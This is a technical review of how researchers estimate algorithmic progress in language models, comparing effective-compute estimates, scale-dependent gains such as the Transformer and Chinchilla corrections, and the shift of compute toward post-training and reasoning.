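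If the estimates are taken at face value, nearly all of this comes from using data better. But neither a nor b is statistically distinguishable from zero, because a higher estimate of one goes with a lower estimate of the other. Only their combined effect is reasonably stable. The team compared about 90 versions of the equation. The ten that best predicted models left out of the fit gave a median halving time of 7.8 months, with a 95 per cent interval from 1.5 to 17.6 months.

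The often-quoted gain of 22,000× is an extrapolation of this trend from 2014 to 2023. Physical compute grew about a million-fold over the same years, so effective compute grew about 22 billion-fold. Physical compute accounts for slightly under two thirds of that growth on a logarithmic scale. No pair of models in the data shows a gain of even 10,000×. Compounding also makes the total far less certain than the annual rate. The interval around the 8.4-month estimate runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, and over nine years the two ends of that interval give total gains of about 17 million× and 190×.

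As a check, the team also graphed the compute needed to reach three levels of performance. The compute needed to match Megatron-LM, a 2019 model, halved every 14.9 months, compared with every 5.9 months for GPT-2 and every 6.9 months for the larger Gopher. These are rates of 1.7×, 4.1× and 3.3× a year, so the estimated rate depends on the target, as it did in computer vision.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives a range of 2× to 6× a year, which is close to the paper's original interval. Ho has since recalculated that interval with updated data and got 1.5× to 64×, with the same central estimate.

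### Catching up with the frontier

Prediction error is an awkward yardstick for recent models, which developers train to be useful rather than to predict Wikipedia. Benchmarks are closer to what people care about, but each one stops being informative once models approach full marks. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, combined 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks into a single capability scale, the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

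capability = k·ln(F) + b

where F is training compute, k is how much capability extra compute buys, and b is the quality of the methods (not the b of the earlier equation). They estimated k from three generations of Llama models, each with four sizes trained in the same way, and got an average of 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year. The compute needed for a given capability therefore fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

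The estimate of software progress depends heavily on k. It is 4× a year with the k of 0.20 from Llama 2, and 20× a year with the k of 0.12 from Llama 3.1. A lower k raises the estimate both by attributing more of the improvement to better methods and by equating each unit of that improvement with more compute.

In *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year*, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) returned to drawing lines on a graph, using models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten benchmarks. Scher drew one line for each of a series of score thresholds and combined their slopes.

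| Source | What it measures | Gain per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Pretraining, by prediction error | 3× | 1.5–64× |
| Ho and colleagues | Most capable models at each date | 6× | 1–50× |
| Ho and colleagues | Models with the best methods at each date | 9× | 3–40× |
| Ho and colleagues | Least compute at a fixed capability | 10× | 2–400× |
| MIRI | Least compute at a fixed score, median line | 16× | – |
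| MIRI | The same, with Scher's weights | about 60× | – |
| Epoch AI | Ho's best guess, including post-training | 10× | 2–50× |

After weighing other evidence, Scher settled on 20× a year, with an 80 per cent interval from 2× to 200×.

One critic objected that the result depended on a few inefficient models. Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3 are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for weaker methods, so a later model can match them with much less compute even if nobody has improved on the best methods. When Scher reran the analysis without those two models, the weighted mean fell from 57× to 44×, the median stayed at 16×, and the critic withdrew the claim. Inefficient models can still distort the line for a single threshold, though. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed one of the same thresholds as Grok 3 about a week later with far less compute, and the line for that threshold implies progress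 of 30,000× a year.

Scher also specifies that the number describes the speed of catching up, or how fast the compute needed to repeat an existing achievement falls. Unlike the leader, a follower can train on a stronger model's outputs, knows the result is possible, and can tune a model to existing benchmarks. Researchers have to infer progress at the frontier, which is how much more the largest run achieves than it would have with last year's methods.

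The catch-up rate, including gains from distillation, is the right one for estimating when a small group could afford to train a dangerous model. Forecasting when a new capability will arrive requires the frontier rate, which is probably lower.

Ho's guess of 10× is a judgement rather than a calculation, and Ho acknowledges that it could easily change. One case behind it compares GPT-3 with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The two used about the same training compute, but gpt-oss-20b scores far better on MMLU, which implies software progress of 2× to 5× a year. Developers publish too little about post-training compute for anyone to measure that part of progress properly.

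One recent result is some evidence against the high estimates. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) used about 7,000 model checkpoints to estimate the highest scores that models typically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. It fitted these ceilings to earlier models and tested them on later ones. On four of six tasks the old ceilings still described the later models to within 2 per cent, while in mathematics the ceiling kept rising. If efficiency were growing tenfold a year on every task, later models should have exceeded the old ceilings on nearly all of them, except where scores were already close to full marks.

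### When better developers use more compute

The 2024 equation assumes that every developer has equally good methods in any given year, which Ho now calls clearly false. *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (Whitfill, 2025) showed how estimates of progress can be biased if the quality of a developer's methods is related to how much compute it uses.

Suppose a model's score rises by one point for every tenfold increase in effective compute. A strong developer uses ten times as much compute as a weak one, and its methods are 3.2 times as efficient, which adds another half point. Over the next year, both developers increase their compute tenfold and the efficiency of their methods by a factor of 3.2.

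| | Compute, year 1 | Score, year 1 | Compute, year 2 | Score, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak developer | 10 | 1.0 | 100 | 2.5 |
| Strong developer | 100 | 2.5 | 1,000 | 4.0 |

An analyst who has only these numbers sees that the developer with ten times the compute scores 1.5 points higher in both years, and concludes that tenfold compute adds 1.5 points. Each developer also gained 1.5 points over the year while its compute grew tenfold, so compute seems to explain the whole gain, and the analyst reports no software progress.

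If the strong developer instead has less compute, the first-year scores are 2.0 for the weak developer and 1.5 for the strong one, so tenfold compute appears to add only half a point. The analyst attributes the remaining one point of each developer's yearly gain to software. At half a point per tenfold increase, that implies software progress of 100× a year. The true rate is 3.2× in both cases.

To see how large the bias could be, Whitfill simulated results for the dataset sizes and dates in Ho's data, with true progress in data efficiency set at 45 per cent a year. The estimate was 16.5 per cent when the quality of methods had a correlation of 0.5 with dataset size, and 93 per cent when the correlation was −0.5. The size of the bias depends on how much developers are assumed to differ, so Whitfill warns against taking these figures too literally.

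The direction of the real bias isn't obvious either. Companies with the best engineers may also have the most data and compute, which would make published estimates too low. But a company with better methods can lead the market while training on less data than its rivals.

Whitfill found one sign that software progress may have been overestimated. Experiments that vary the amount of data while keeping the method fixed put β at about 0.37, against 0.04 in the 2024 paper. The growth rate is b/β, so if β is nine times too small, the growth rate is nine times too large. Correcting the whole 3× estimate this way would reduce it to 3^(1/9), or about 1.13× a year. Whitfill calls this a first-pass argument, and the 2024 paper attributes the difference in β to the range of compute in its data, most of which lies where the two curves have similar slopes. Ho nevertheless describes the criticism as "potentially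 quite a devastating rebuttal".

Taking k from families of models that share a recipe, as Ho and colleagues did in 2025, largely removes this bias from the estimated effect of compute, but every result then depends on twelve Llama models. Whitfill would prefer to use experiments, or changes in compute that are unrelated to how good a developer's methods are.

### What should count as an efficiency gain

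Byrnes, whose *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* appeared in February 2026, thinks the usual rates mix together things that should be kept apart. He sorts progress since 2018 into five categories:

- improvements to the core learning algorithm, such as new architectures and optimisers
- techniques that let models handle long texts
- optimisations that make particular chips run a particular training job faster
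- better data, including text from experts and from other models
- changes such as reinforcement learning that he doesn't think are really about efficiency

He credits the first category with less than 10× in total since 2018, or about 30 per cent a year, excluding the Transformer and a correction to the balance between model size and data. Mixture-of-experts designs account for perhaps 3× of that. He can't quantify the gain from the long-text techniques. Optimisations matter a great deal, but their gains are limited because a chip can't be busy more than 100 per cent of the time.

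He argues that the eight-month halving time mostly reflects a few old changes whose benefit grows with scale, an argument he takes from *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*. His charge of double-counting concerns a different number: Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei guessed in 2025 that improvements in methods and in the efficient use of hardware were worth about 4× a year.

Suppose a developer doubles its number of chips, and the extra communication between them cuts utilisation from 60 to 40 per cent of their top speed. Engineers then restore it to 60 per cent, so the developer performs twice as many FLOP a day as it did before adding the chips. Recording the repair as a 1.5× algorithmic gain and multiplying it by the doubling in chips gives 3×, because it counts the repair twice. The same double counting happens when engineers adapt training to a new chip's faster, less precise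 arithmetic, if the chip's quoted price-performance already assumes that arithmetic.

This is a fair warning about companies' internal figures, which outsiders can't check, though it isn't known whether Amodei counted this way. It doesn't apply to the 2024 estimate, which is based on the numbers of parameters and tokens, not on how heavily the chips were used. Byrnes also reads Amodei as implying a gain of at least 3,000× over seven years, but Amodei gave 4× as the current rate and 1.68× as the rate for 2020.

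Byrnes acknowledges that his own numbers are rough and that he has never trained a language model. He raised his estimate for the first category from 3–5× to 10× after readers listed techniques he had left out. One reader also argued that reinforcement learning does belong in the count, since a small model trained with it can match a larger one trained without it.

### GPT-2 for $73

Byrnes checked these categories against nanochat, a small open project by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy. In 2019, OpenAI trained GPT-2 on 32 of Google's TPU chips for a week, which cost about $43,000 at $8 per chip-hour. By early 2026, Karpathy could match GPT-2's score on a set of 22 tests in three hours on one machine with eight H100s, for about $73. The cost had fallen roughly 600-fold in seven years, or by a factor of about 2.5 a year.

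| Source of the saving | Byrnes's guess | Equivalent per year |
|---|---|---|
| Cheaper hardware | 6× | 1.29× |
| Better learning algorithm | 5× | 1.26× |
| Optimisation | 2.5× | 1.14× |
| Better data | 8× | 1.35× |
| All four together | 600× | 2.5× |

Only the hardware figure comes from a measured trend. Byrnes chose the others to be plausible and to multiply to the right total, so they show that his account can fit the case but not that it is right. If the split is roughly correct, though, much of the fall in cost isn't software progress in the sense that effective compute requires, because cheaper hardware and higher chip utilization don't change the number of FLOP. The learning algorithm and the data together account for a 40-fold saving, or 1.7× a year.

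Hans Gundlach, who led the experiments that Byrnes relies on, broke down a similar saving in *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* (2026). Training the largest GPT-2 originally cost up to $50,000, and Karpathy reproduced it in 2024 for $672. Gundlach attributes a factor of 10 to cheaper hardware and a factor of 3 to using fewer FLOP, which leaves a factor of about 2.5 for using the chips better. The inputs could easily be wrong by a factor of four, mainly because nobody outside OpenAI knows how many passes it made through GPT-2's training text.

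Gundlach has firmer evidence from a public competition to train a small model to a fixed prediction error as fast as possible. The competition fixes the text and the model's approximate size, and every record comes with its code. Since GPT-2, the FLOP needed have fallen about 30-fold, or 1.6× a year. A rough allowance for better data and better use of it raises this to about 2.2×. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han found a joint gain of 1.57× for recipes and data. Like their experiment, the competition is limited in scale, and some of its tricks probably work only on small models.

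### A range to defend

Estimates of software progress may disagree partly because they cover different periods. Ho and colleagues found that growth on their capability scale roughly doubled around April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If compute grew fivefold a year throughout and k stayed at 0.168, compute accounts for 0.27 units a year in both periods. The remainder implies software progress of about 1.6× a year before the change and 12× after it.

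That calculation is rough. Their test for acceleration gave a false positive 38 per cent of the time on simulated data with none. The estimates of F also may not fully include the post-training compute used by reasoning models, which appeared soon after the change. Still, a low rate for the older period and Ho's 10× for the recent one could both be about right.

For pretraining up to 2023, a range of 1.5× to 6× a year seems defensible, with 3× as a reasonable central value. A long-run average near 10× is hard to believe, because DeepSeek-V3, released almost six years after GPT-2, would then have to be about a million times as efficient, and Ho notes that their algorithms don't look very different. For the years since 2023, Ho's range of 2× to 50× is about as narrow as the evidence allows, and its upper part mostly describes followers. A forecaster concerned with the largest runs would do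 better to stay between 2× and about 10×.

This wide range has little effect on a forecast that just extends the recent trend in capability. With Llama 2's value of k, fivefold annual growth in compute adds 0.32 units of capability a year and software adds 0.26. With Llama 3.1's value, the contributions are 0.19 and 0.40. The totals are almost identical, so both values give nearly the same date as long as compute keeps growing at its present rate. If compute stopped growing and software carried on as before, progress would slow by more than half under Llama 2's value and by about a third under Llama 3.1's.

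## Whether one multiplier holds at every scale of training

Most estimates of software progress assume that a better method saves the same share of compute in training runs of every size. Scale-dependent innovations break this assumption because their compute-equivalent gain varies with the amount of training compute. If a few such innovations produced much of the past gain, some of the progress that forecasters attribute to a steady flow of new algorithms came from making training runs larger.

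### How one change can look like a trend

Suppose the part of the error above the floor falls as C^(−a) with the old method and as C^(−b) with the new one:

old method: L − E = P·C^(−a)

new method: L − E = Q·C^(−b)

P and Q are constants. To match a new model trained with C FLOP, the old method needs C′ FLOP, where P·C′^(−a) = Q·C^(−b). Solving for C′ and dividing by C gives the compute-equivalent gain:

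gain = C′/C = (P/Q)^(1/a) · C^(b/a − 1)

If a and b are equal, the last factor is 1 and the gain is the same at every scale. If b is 30 per cent larger than a, the gain grows as C^0.3, so it doubles with each tenfold rise in compute. With compute growing fivefold a year, algorithms would appear to improve 1.6-fold a year even if nobody devised a new one after the first. Byrnes imagines a field that adopts the Transformer in 2018 and never changes its algorithms again. If larger runs make the Transformer's advantage over older networks ten times as big by 2025, the usual method counts that as tenfold algorithmic progress.

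When Ho and colleagues estimated progress from benchmarks, they assumed that better methods add the same amount of capability at every level of compute. They left the possibility that methods change the slope of capability against compute for future work. Their estimates of the slope fell from Llama 2 to Llama 3.1, but a few models from one developer are weak evidence.

### Testing the parts and the whole

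In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (ICML 2026), Hans Gundlach and colleagues looked for slope changes directly. They began with ablations on a modern Transformer with 3.6 million parameters, swapping one component at a time for an alternative and measuring how much more compute the model then needed to reach a fixed error.

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising the input of each layer instead of its output | 1.87× |
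| AdamW instead of plain gradient descent as the optimiser | 1.67× |
| Rotary instead of sinusoidal encoding of word positions | 1.44× |
| SwiGLU instead of GeLU as the activation function | 1.17× |
| A simpler form of normalisation, RMSNorm | 1.09× |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05× |

Multiplying gains measured one component at a time overstates their combined effect. When Gundlach and colleagues reverted four components together to approximate the original 2017 Transformer, multiplying the separate results gave a predicted loss of 3.55×, but the measured loss was only 1.33×. They also compared the modern Transformer with an LSTM, an older recurrent network that reads text one token at a time and carries a memory forward. Multiplication gave a predicted gain of 21.7×, but the measured gain was 7.9×. By analogy, they suggest that a Model T engine would probably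 run worse in a modern car than in a Model T, so replacing one part at a time exaggerates each part's contribution.

The size of the shortfall depends on the method. Curves fitted across many model sizes give combined gains of 1.33× and 7.9×, while comparing individual training runs gives 2.7× and 5.9×, respectively.

Gundlach and colleagues then added estimates from other studies for things they hadn't tested: 2× for mixture-of-experts designs, 3× for better data and 1.6× for better ways of splitting text into tokens. This brought the total to about 76×, still about 1/290 of the 22,000× estimate for the same period.

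Their scaling runs offer an explanation. They trained LSTMs and Transformers at a range of sizes, up to about 29 million parameters, and fitted an exponent to each family. It was 0.067 for the LSTM, 0.089 for the early Transformer and 0.093 for the modern one. Most of the increase came from the move to Transformers, and the refinements made since 2017 added little. The ratio of the modern Transformer's exponent to the LSTM's, b/a, is 0.093/0.067, or 1.39, so the modern Transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows 2.4-fold with each tenfold rise in compute.

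The following breakdown comes from extending these curves to 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP, the budget used for 2023, and adding some estimates from other studies.

| Change | Gain | Share of logarithmic gain |
|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352× | 72% |
| Correcting the balance between model size and data | 3.7× | 16% |
| Changes whose gain is the same at every scale | 2.6× | 12% |
| Total | 3,360× | 100% |

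The first two changes depend on scale and account for 88 per cent of the logarithmic gain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had estimated a constant multiplier of about 7× for the Transformer and attributed only about 20 per cent of the gain to it.

These figures come from the paper's November 2026 revision. The abstract on the ICML website still gives a total of 6,930×, and much of the commentary quotes more than 20,000×, which comes from extending earlier curves to about 10^23 FLOP. The revision also widens the gap between the reconstruction and the 22,000× estimate from about threefold to 6.5-fold. Better data, errors in the exponents or many small innovations could explain the gap.

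### The Chinchilla correction

The second scale-dependent change corrected a mistake about how to allocate training compute. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens of text takes about 6ND FLOP, so with a fixed amount of compute, C, a developer can increase N only by reducing D. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI recommended putting most of any increase in compute into parameters, with N growing as C^0.73 and D as C^0.27. In 2022, Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind found that N and D should grow at roughly equal rates, and trained a model called Chinchilla to demonstrate this.

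Gundlach and colleagues calculated the gain from the published formulas instead of running an experiment. Their formulas give these results:

| Budget (FLOP) | Kaplan's split | Chinchilla's split | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^20 | 1.4 billion parameters, 12 billion tokens | 0.6 billion parameters, 26 billion tokens | 1.2× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 | 50 billion parameters, 43 billion tokens | 6 billion parameters, 370 billion tokens | 3.7× |
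| 10^25 | 6.4 trillion parameters, 260 billion tokens | 120 billion parameters, 14 trillion tokens | 46× |

At about 10^19 FLOP the two recipes are almost equally good, so researchers working at that scale had little reason to notice the error. Byrnes suggests that they found it fairly soon after it began to matter, and that doing so took many expensive runs.

The calculation probably overstates what developers gained, because they hadn't followed the 2020 recipe exactly. For GPT-3's compute budget, Kaplan's formula recommends about 500 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI used 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens. At that budget, moving from Kaplan's split to Chinchilla's would have reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 11, while moving from OpenAI's actual split would have reduced it by a factor of only about 3. The 46× in the last row holds only if a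 developer would have used 10^25 FLOP to train a 6.4-trillion-parameter model without noticing that the model had far too little training text.

### The same models, improving by 63 per cent a year or not at all

When gains depend on scale, the measured rate of progress depends on the reference algorithm. Gundlach and colleagues illustrate this with a series of mixture-of-experts Transformers that all use the same methods, each trained with more compute than the last. The series' efficiency multiplier grows by 63 per cent a year when measured against LSTMs, but stays at 2× when measured against dense Transformers, which use all their parameters on every token. Both results are correct on the paper's assumptions, because LSTMs improve less with added compute than the newer models do, while dense Transformers improve at the same rate.

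Forecasters can easily count the gain from Transformers' steeper scaling slope twice. A scaling law fitted to Transformers already includes that gain, and multiplying compute by an efficiency trend measured partly against LSTMs adds it again. The usual 3× estimate is open to this problem, since 127 of the 230 models behind *Algorithmic progress in language models* were not Transformers. A forecaster who starts from today's models needs to know how fast methods are improving on those models, and even a precise trend measured from 2012 can't provide that rate.

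The multiplier also depends on which recurrent network the Transformer is compared with. In *xLSTM Scaling Laws*, Beck, Schweighofer and colleagues (2025) compared Transformers with a redesigned LSTM that some of them had helped to develop. They trained 672 models with between 2.8 × 10^18 and 8.5 × 10^22 FLOP, and the new LSTM made smaller errors for the same compute throughout that range. Switching from this design to the Transformer would therefore reduce efficiency. Some of the new LSTM's advantage comes from the long passages in the test, because a Transformer's compute rises with the square of the length of the text, while the new LSTM's rises in proportion to it. Still, the 352× gain is measured against the LSTMs people could build in 2012, so it doesn't show that recurrent networks in general scale badly.

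### From 10^17 to 10^22 FLOP

The 3,360× figure comes from very small experiments. The largest LSTM runs used about 10^17 FLOP, so the figure depends on extending a line across five orders of magnitude, which Epoch AI describes as heroic. Over that range, small errors in the slope greatly change the result. If the difference between the LSTM and Transformer exponents were 25 per cent smaller or larger, with the error at 10^16 FLOP held at its measured value, the total would be 485× or 35,860× respectively. In either case, the two scale-dependent changes would still account for most of the gain on a logarithmic scale.

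The curves fit the data closely. A larger worry is that Gundlach and colleagues may not have tuned the older networks well enough. They tuned the learning rate separately for each kind of network, but acknowledge that a more thorough search might give the LSTM a better slope. Researchers spent years learning how to scale Transformers, and nobody has put similar effort into the plain LSTM. On the other hand, the models read only 128 tokens at a time. An earlier study attributed the Transformer's better scaling to its use of long contexts, so longer passages might have shown a bigger difference.

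Tuning can affect whether the gain from a better optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a network's parameters, appears to shrink with scale. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) compared ten optimisers and found that the advantage of the fastest over the standard AdamW fell from 1.4× in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1× in models with 1.2 billion. But *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* (2025) found that the gains from this kind of optimiser hold up in larger models if researchers adjust settings such as the learning rate correctly as the models grow. Incorrect settings could also make a good older method seem to scale badly.

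The paper includes no experiments on data. Its estimate of a 3-fold gain from better datasets comes from the literature, and Patel and Han later measured a 12-fold gain from data in their own small runs. Better data could also make the scaling curve steeper or shallower. Scale dependence poorly explains the recent year in which capabilities rose while training compute barely grew, and Epoch AI thinks better data is the more likely cause.

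There is fairly good evidence that the Transformer's advantage grows with scale, but nobody knows how large that advantage is at the frontier, so it would be a mistake to treat 3,360× as a measured quantity.

### Other methods that gain from scale

Larger experiments have found other slope changes, though much smaller ones. Gundlach and colleagues treated the benefit of mixture-of-experts networks as a constant 2×. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Greater Leverage*, trained more than 300 models and found that the benefit grows with compute. Their formula predicted a gain of more than 7× at 10^22 FLOP. To check this prediction, they used the same trillion tokens to train a mixture-of-experts model that uses 0.85 billion parameters per token and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with less than a seventh of the compute.

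Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, estimated a much larger gain of 20× at 10^20 FLOP, rising above 40× beyond 10^25. Part of this comes from using many small experts, the sub-networks the model chooses from for each token, instead of a few large ones. Both they and Tian and colleagues find that the gain grows slowly. With each tenfold increase in compute, it rises by about 15 per cent according to Krajewski and colleagues, and by about 26 per cent according to Tian and colleagues' formula for their most efficient design. If compute grows fivefold a year, models that showed no yearly improvement against dense Transformers would then improve by roughly 10 to 18 per cent a year.

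Earlier studies had found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts networks shrinks in larger models. Krajewski and colleagues trace this finding to two choices in those studies, which trained every model on the same amount of text and kept the experts at a fixed size. Theory doesn't settle whether the advantage changes with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026) derives the same scaling exponents as for dense networks when it counts only the parameters in use, and identifies conditions in which adding experts mainly changes the constants.

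Chen, Vegesna and colleagues (2026) tested slopes more carefully in *How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents*. They challenged the usual view that changes to a network's design alter the constants in a scaling law but not the exponent. They used networks that gain layers during training, on the theory that models learn simple patterns first and need depth later. They worked out a separate scaling recipe for every design, which reduces the risk that poor tuning explains the result.

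Their best design reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.55 at 10^20 FLOP. They then trained a model with eight times as much compute as any run used to fit the curves, and its error matched the prediction. The gain was 1.8× at that model's 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, and they project 2.7× at 10^25. The slope therefore does change at a scale ten thousand times that of the LSTM experiments, but each tenfold rise in compute increases the gain by only about 11 per cent, whereas it multiplied the Transformer's gain over the LSTM by 2.4.

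### If compute stops growing

Scale dependence weakens the case for projecting algorithmic progress as a separate trend, and strengthens the case for watching compute. Multiplying the gain by C gives effective compute:

log(effective compute) = (b/a)·log C + constant

With b/a at 1.3, a tenfold increase in physical compute raises effective compute by 1.3 orders of magnitude. A forecaster who records fivefold annual growth in compute and threefold annual growth in efficiency would expect efficiency to keep tripling each year if compute stopped growing. But if larger runs account for a factor of 1.6 of that threefold gain, efficiency would then grow only about 1.9× a year, and effective compute would take 3.7 years to grow tenfold instead of 2.1. Whitfill and colleagues also tied algorithmic progress to compute, but through the experiments that lead to new ideas. The slowdown described here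 would occur even if researchers kept finding new ideas at the same rate.

Gundlach and colleagues similarly conclude that small developers gained much less from better algorithms than large ones did. For training runs of around 10^16 FLOP, the gain may have been only 20×, less than the 32× that Moore's law (the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip) would give over ten years. Developers who could afford much larger runs saw gains in the thousands.

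Forethought considers what this means for a future in which AI does the research but total compute stays fixed, and finds that it could lower or raise the expected rate of progress. The argument for lowering it uses the paper's earlier figures. Between 2017 and 2025, algorithmic efficiency rose 21,400× when measured at the growing scale of compute, but 155× when measured at a constant 10^18 FLOP. At that constant scale, efficiency doubled every 13 months instead of about every seven, and most of the gain came from a single change, the Transformer. If the future resembles the past, progress at fixed compute should be correspondingly slower.

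The argument for raising the estimate is that the future may not resemble the past. Forethought pictures pools of algorithms, each useful only above a certain amount of compute. Researchers working with 10^32 FLOP might find many good methods that do nothing at 10^27, and the old rate is little guide to how many there are. Forethought compares this to brains. A human brain is largely a scaled-up primate brain, yet people can do many calculations that no other primate can. This makes large gains conceivable but gives no reason to expect them at any particular scale, whereas the lower estimate is at least based on a measured slope.

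The two arguments also apply to different situations. Someone who fixes compute at 10^18 FLOP loses most of the Transformer's benefit, but an AI company whose compute stopped growing today could still train with more than 10^26 FLOP. If its researchers found a method whose performance improved much faster with compute, they could immediately get a gain that the Transformer reached only after years of growth in compute. Epoch AI accepts that this could happen, but suspects that such methods are hard to find, since researchers would otherwise have found them already. It concludes that limits on compute make a software-driven explosion less likely but don't rule it out.

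Policies that limit the size of training runs look better on this account. Forethought discusses a proposed international agreement that would cap runs at 10^24 FLOP and also ban some research on algorithms, because the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold each year. If much of that fall depends on larger runs, the cap would stay effective for longer and the research ban would matter less. The AI 2040 plan looks worse, because it would let runs grow from 10^26 to 10^32 FLOP by 2035 while trying to slow algorithmic progress, and larger runs make good methods easier to notice. In Forethought's example, even a badly built Transformer might now beat an LSTM by 100× when a good one would beat it by 1,000×, and researchers would notice either improvement.

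It is less clear whether limits on compute would also make such methods harder to discover, though Josephson argues that they would, as do Gundlach and colleagues. A reader of Josephson's essay objected that its three largest advances all began at tiny scale. The LSTM experiments partly support this objection. Gundlach and colleagues needed only three days on eight V100 chips, a model first sold in 2017, to see that the Transformer's curve was steeper. A research group with few chips could find a change of that size by comparing slopes instead of single results. Chen and colleagues found smaller slope changes, which are harder to detect, and needed runs a thousand times larger to find them.

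## Which computation to count now that models also learn and reason after pretraining

The scaling slopes that Gundlach and colleagues compared all describe pretraining. Forecasters adopted effective compute when pretraining made up nearly all of a model's training, so they rarely had to say which computation they meant. Developers now use compute in at least five ways.

| Use of compute | When the developer pays | Place in the usual count |
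|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Once for each base model | Included |
| Reinforcement learning | Once for each released model | Included where anyone can estimate it |
| Generating training data with other models | Before or during training | Mostly left out |
| Experiments | All the time | Left out |
| Reasoning before an answer | Every time someone uses the model | Left out |

Leaving something out does little harm if it grows in step with pretraining. Since late 2024 these five have grown at very different rates.

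### GPT-5 and the models since

GPT-5, released in August 2025, probably took less compute to train than GPT-4.5, released six months earlier. Each earlier whole-number GPT generation had used about 100 times as much as the one before, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* calculates that GPT-5 would have needed about 10^27 FLOP of pretraining to stay on that trend. GPT-5 still beat GPT-4.5 on many useful tasks, including coding and search.

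Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 on 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips for 90 to 165 days. If the chips ran at a third of their top speed, the training run used between 10^26 and 5 × 10^26 FLOP. The outside estimate of 4 × 10^27 FLOP that Mertens and colleagues used therefore looks much too high.

Epoch AI attributes the drop to new reasoning techniques that made post-training far more productive. Before then, most developers had used about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for post-training. In Epoch AI's illustration, $20 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the new post-training matches $200 million of pretraining plus $2 million of the old kind, at about a ninth of the total cost. OpenAI probably couldn't apply the techniques at GPT-4.5's size immediately, because that would have taken more experiments, more training data and more time than it had under competitive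 pressure.

Other developers' models also fell behind the trend of fivefold annual growth. In the two and a half years after GPT-4, most state-of-the-art models used less than three times its training compute, when the trend would have meant 56 times as much. Some training runs were larger, but they didn't clearly produce better models.

The most recent disclosure supports the same conclusion. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, reported that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. Anthropic has clarified that this includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026). Nesov replied there that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could have used more, since the statement covers only "most" models.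 Even so, the largest runs had reached about 10^25 FLOP by 2023, and three years of fivefold annual growth would have taken them past 10^27.

Epoch AI expected the break to be temporary and predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. By one estimate, developers were increasing post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that pace, post-training compute would soon rival pretraining compute, and tripling it would then nearly triple the whole training compute budget.

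OpenAI has since released GPT-6, and some evidence suggests that pretraining is advancing again. Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026) gives the prediction error of OpenAI's base models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Cotra and Denain (2026) find in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the error fell by 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, about seven times as fast. Raschka (2026) says in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* that the data confirm pretraining still brings gains. But the error alone doesn't show how much of the improvement came from larger runs and how much from better methods or more relevant training data.

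### What the first reasoning models were worth

OpenAI's o1, the first reasoning model, appeared in late 2024. In Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025), Ho and Berg estimated how much more pretraining compute the non-reasoning GPT-4o would have needed to match it. They fitted an S-shaped curve relating pretraining compute to benchmark scores for OpenAI's GPT models, found the compute at which the curve reached o1's score, and divided that by the compute used for GPT-4o.

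On GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, the estimate was about 9×. They made the same estimate for two sets of competition mathematics problems, MATH level 5 and OTIS Mock AIME, and for Anthropic's move from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The Claude estimates ranged from 1× to 100×, centred around 10×. The reasoning models had probably used less than 20 per cent more training compute than the models they were compared with.

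Much of the computation had shifted to when the model is used. Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as many tokens as its predecessor, and its extended thinking mode multiplied that by another 10 to 20. Ho and Berg attribute roughly half the gain to the new training and half to the longer thinking, so a 10× gain would split, on a logarithmic scale, into about 3.2× from each. The training half also includes some benefit from longer answers.

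The gain also varied by task. About 10 per cent of the benchmarks on which Ho and Berg could compare such pairs showed essentially no improvement. Reasoning barely helped models write fiction or guess where someone had taken a photograph. The pairs are partly guesswork, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet may differ from its predecessor in more than reasoning. The estimate may be too low, because better pretraining methods had helped the later models on the fitted curve.

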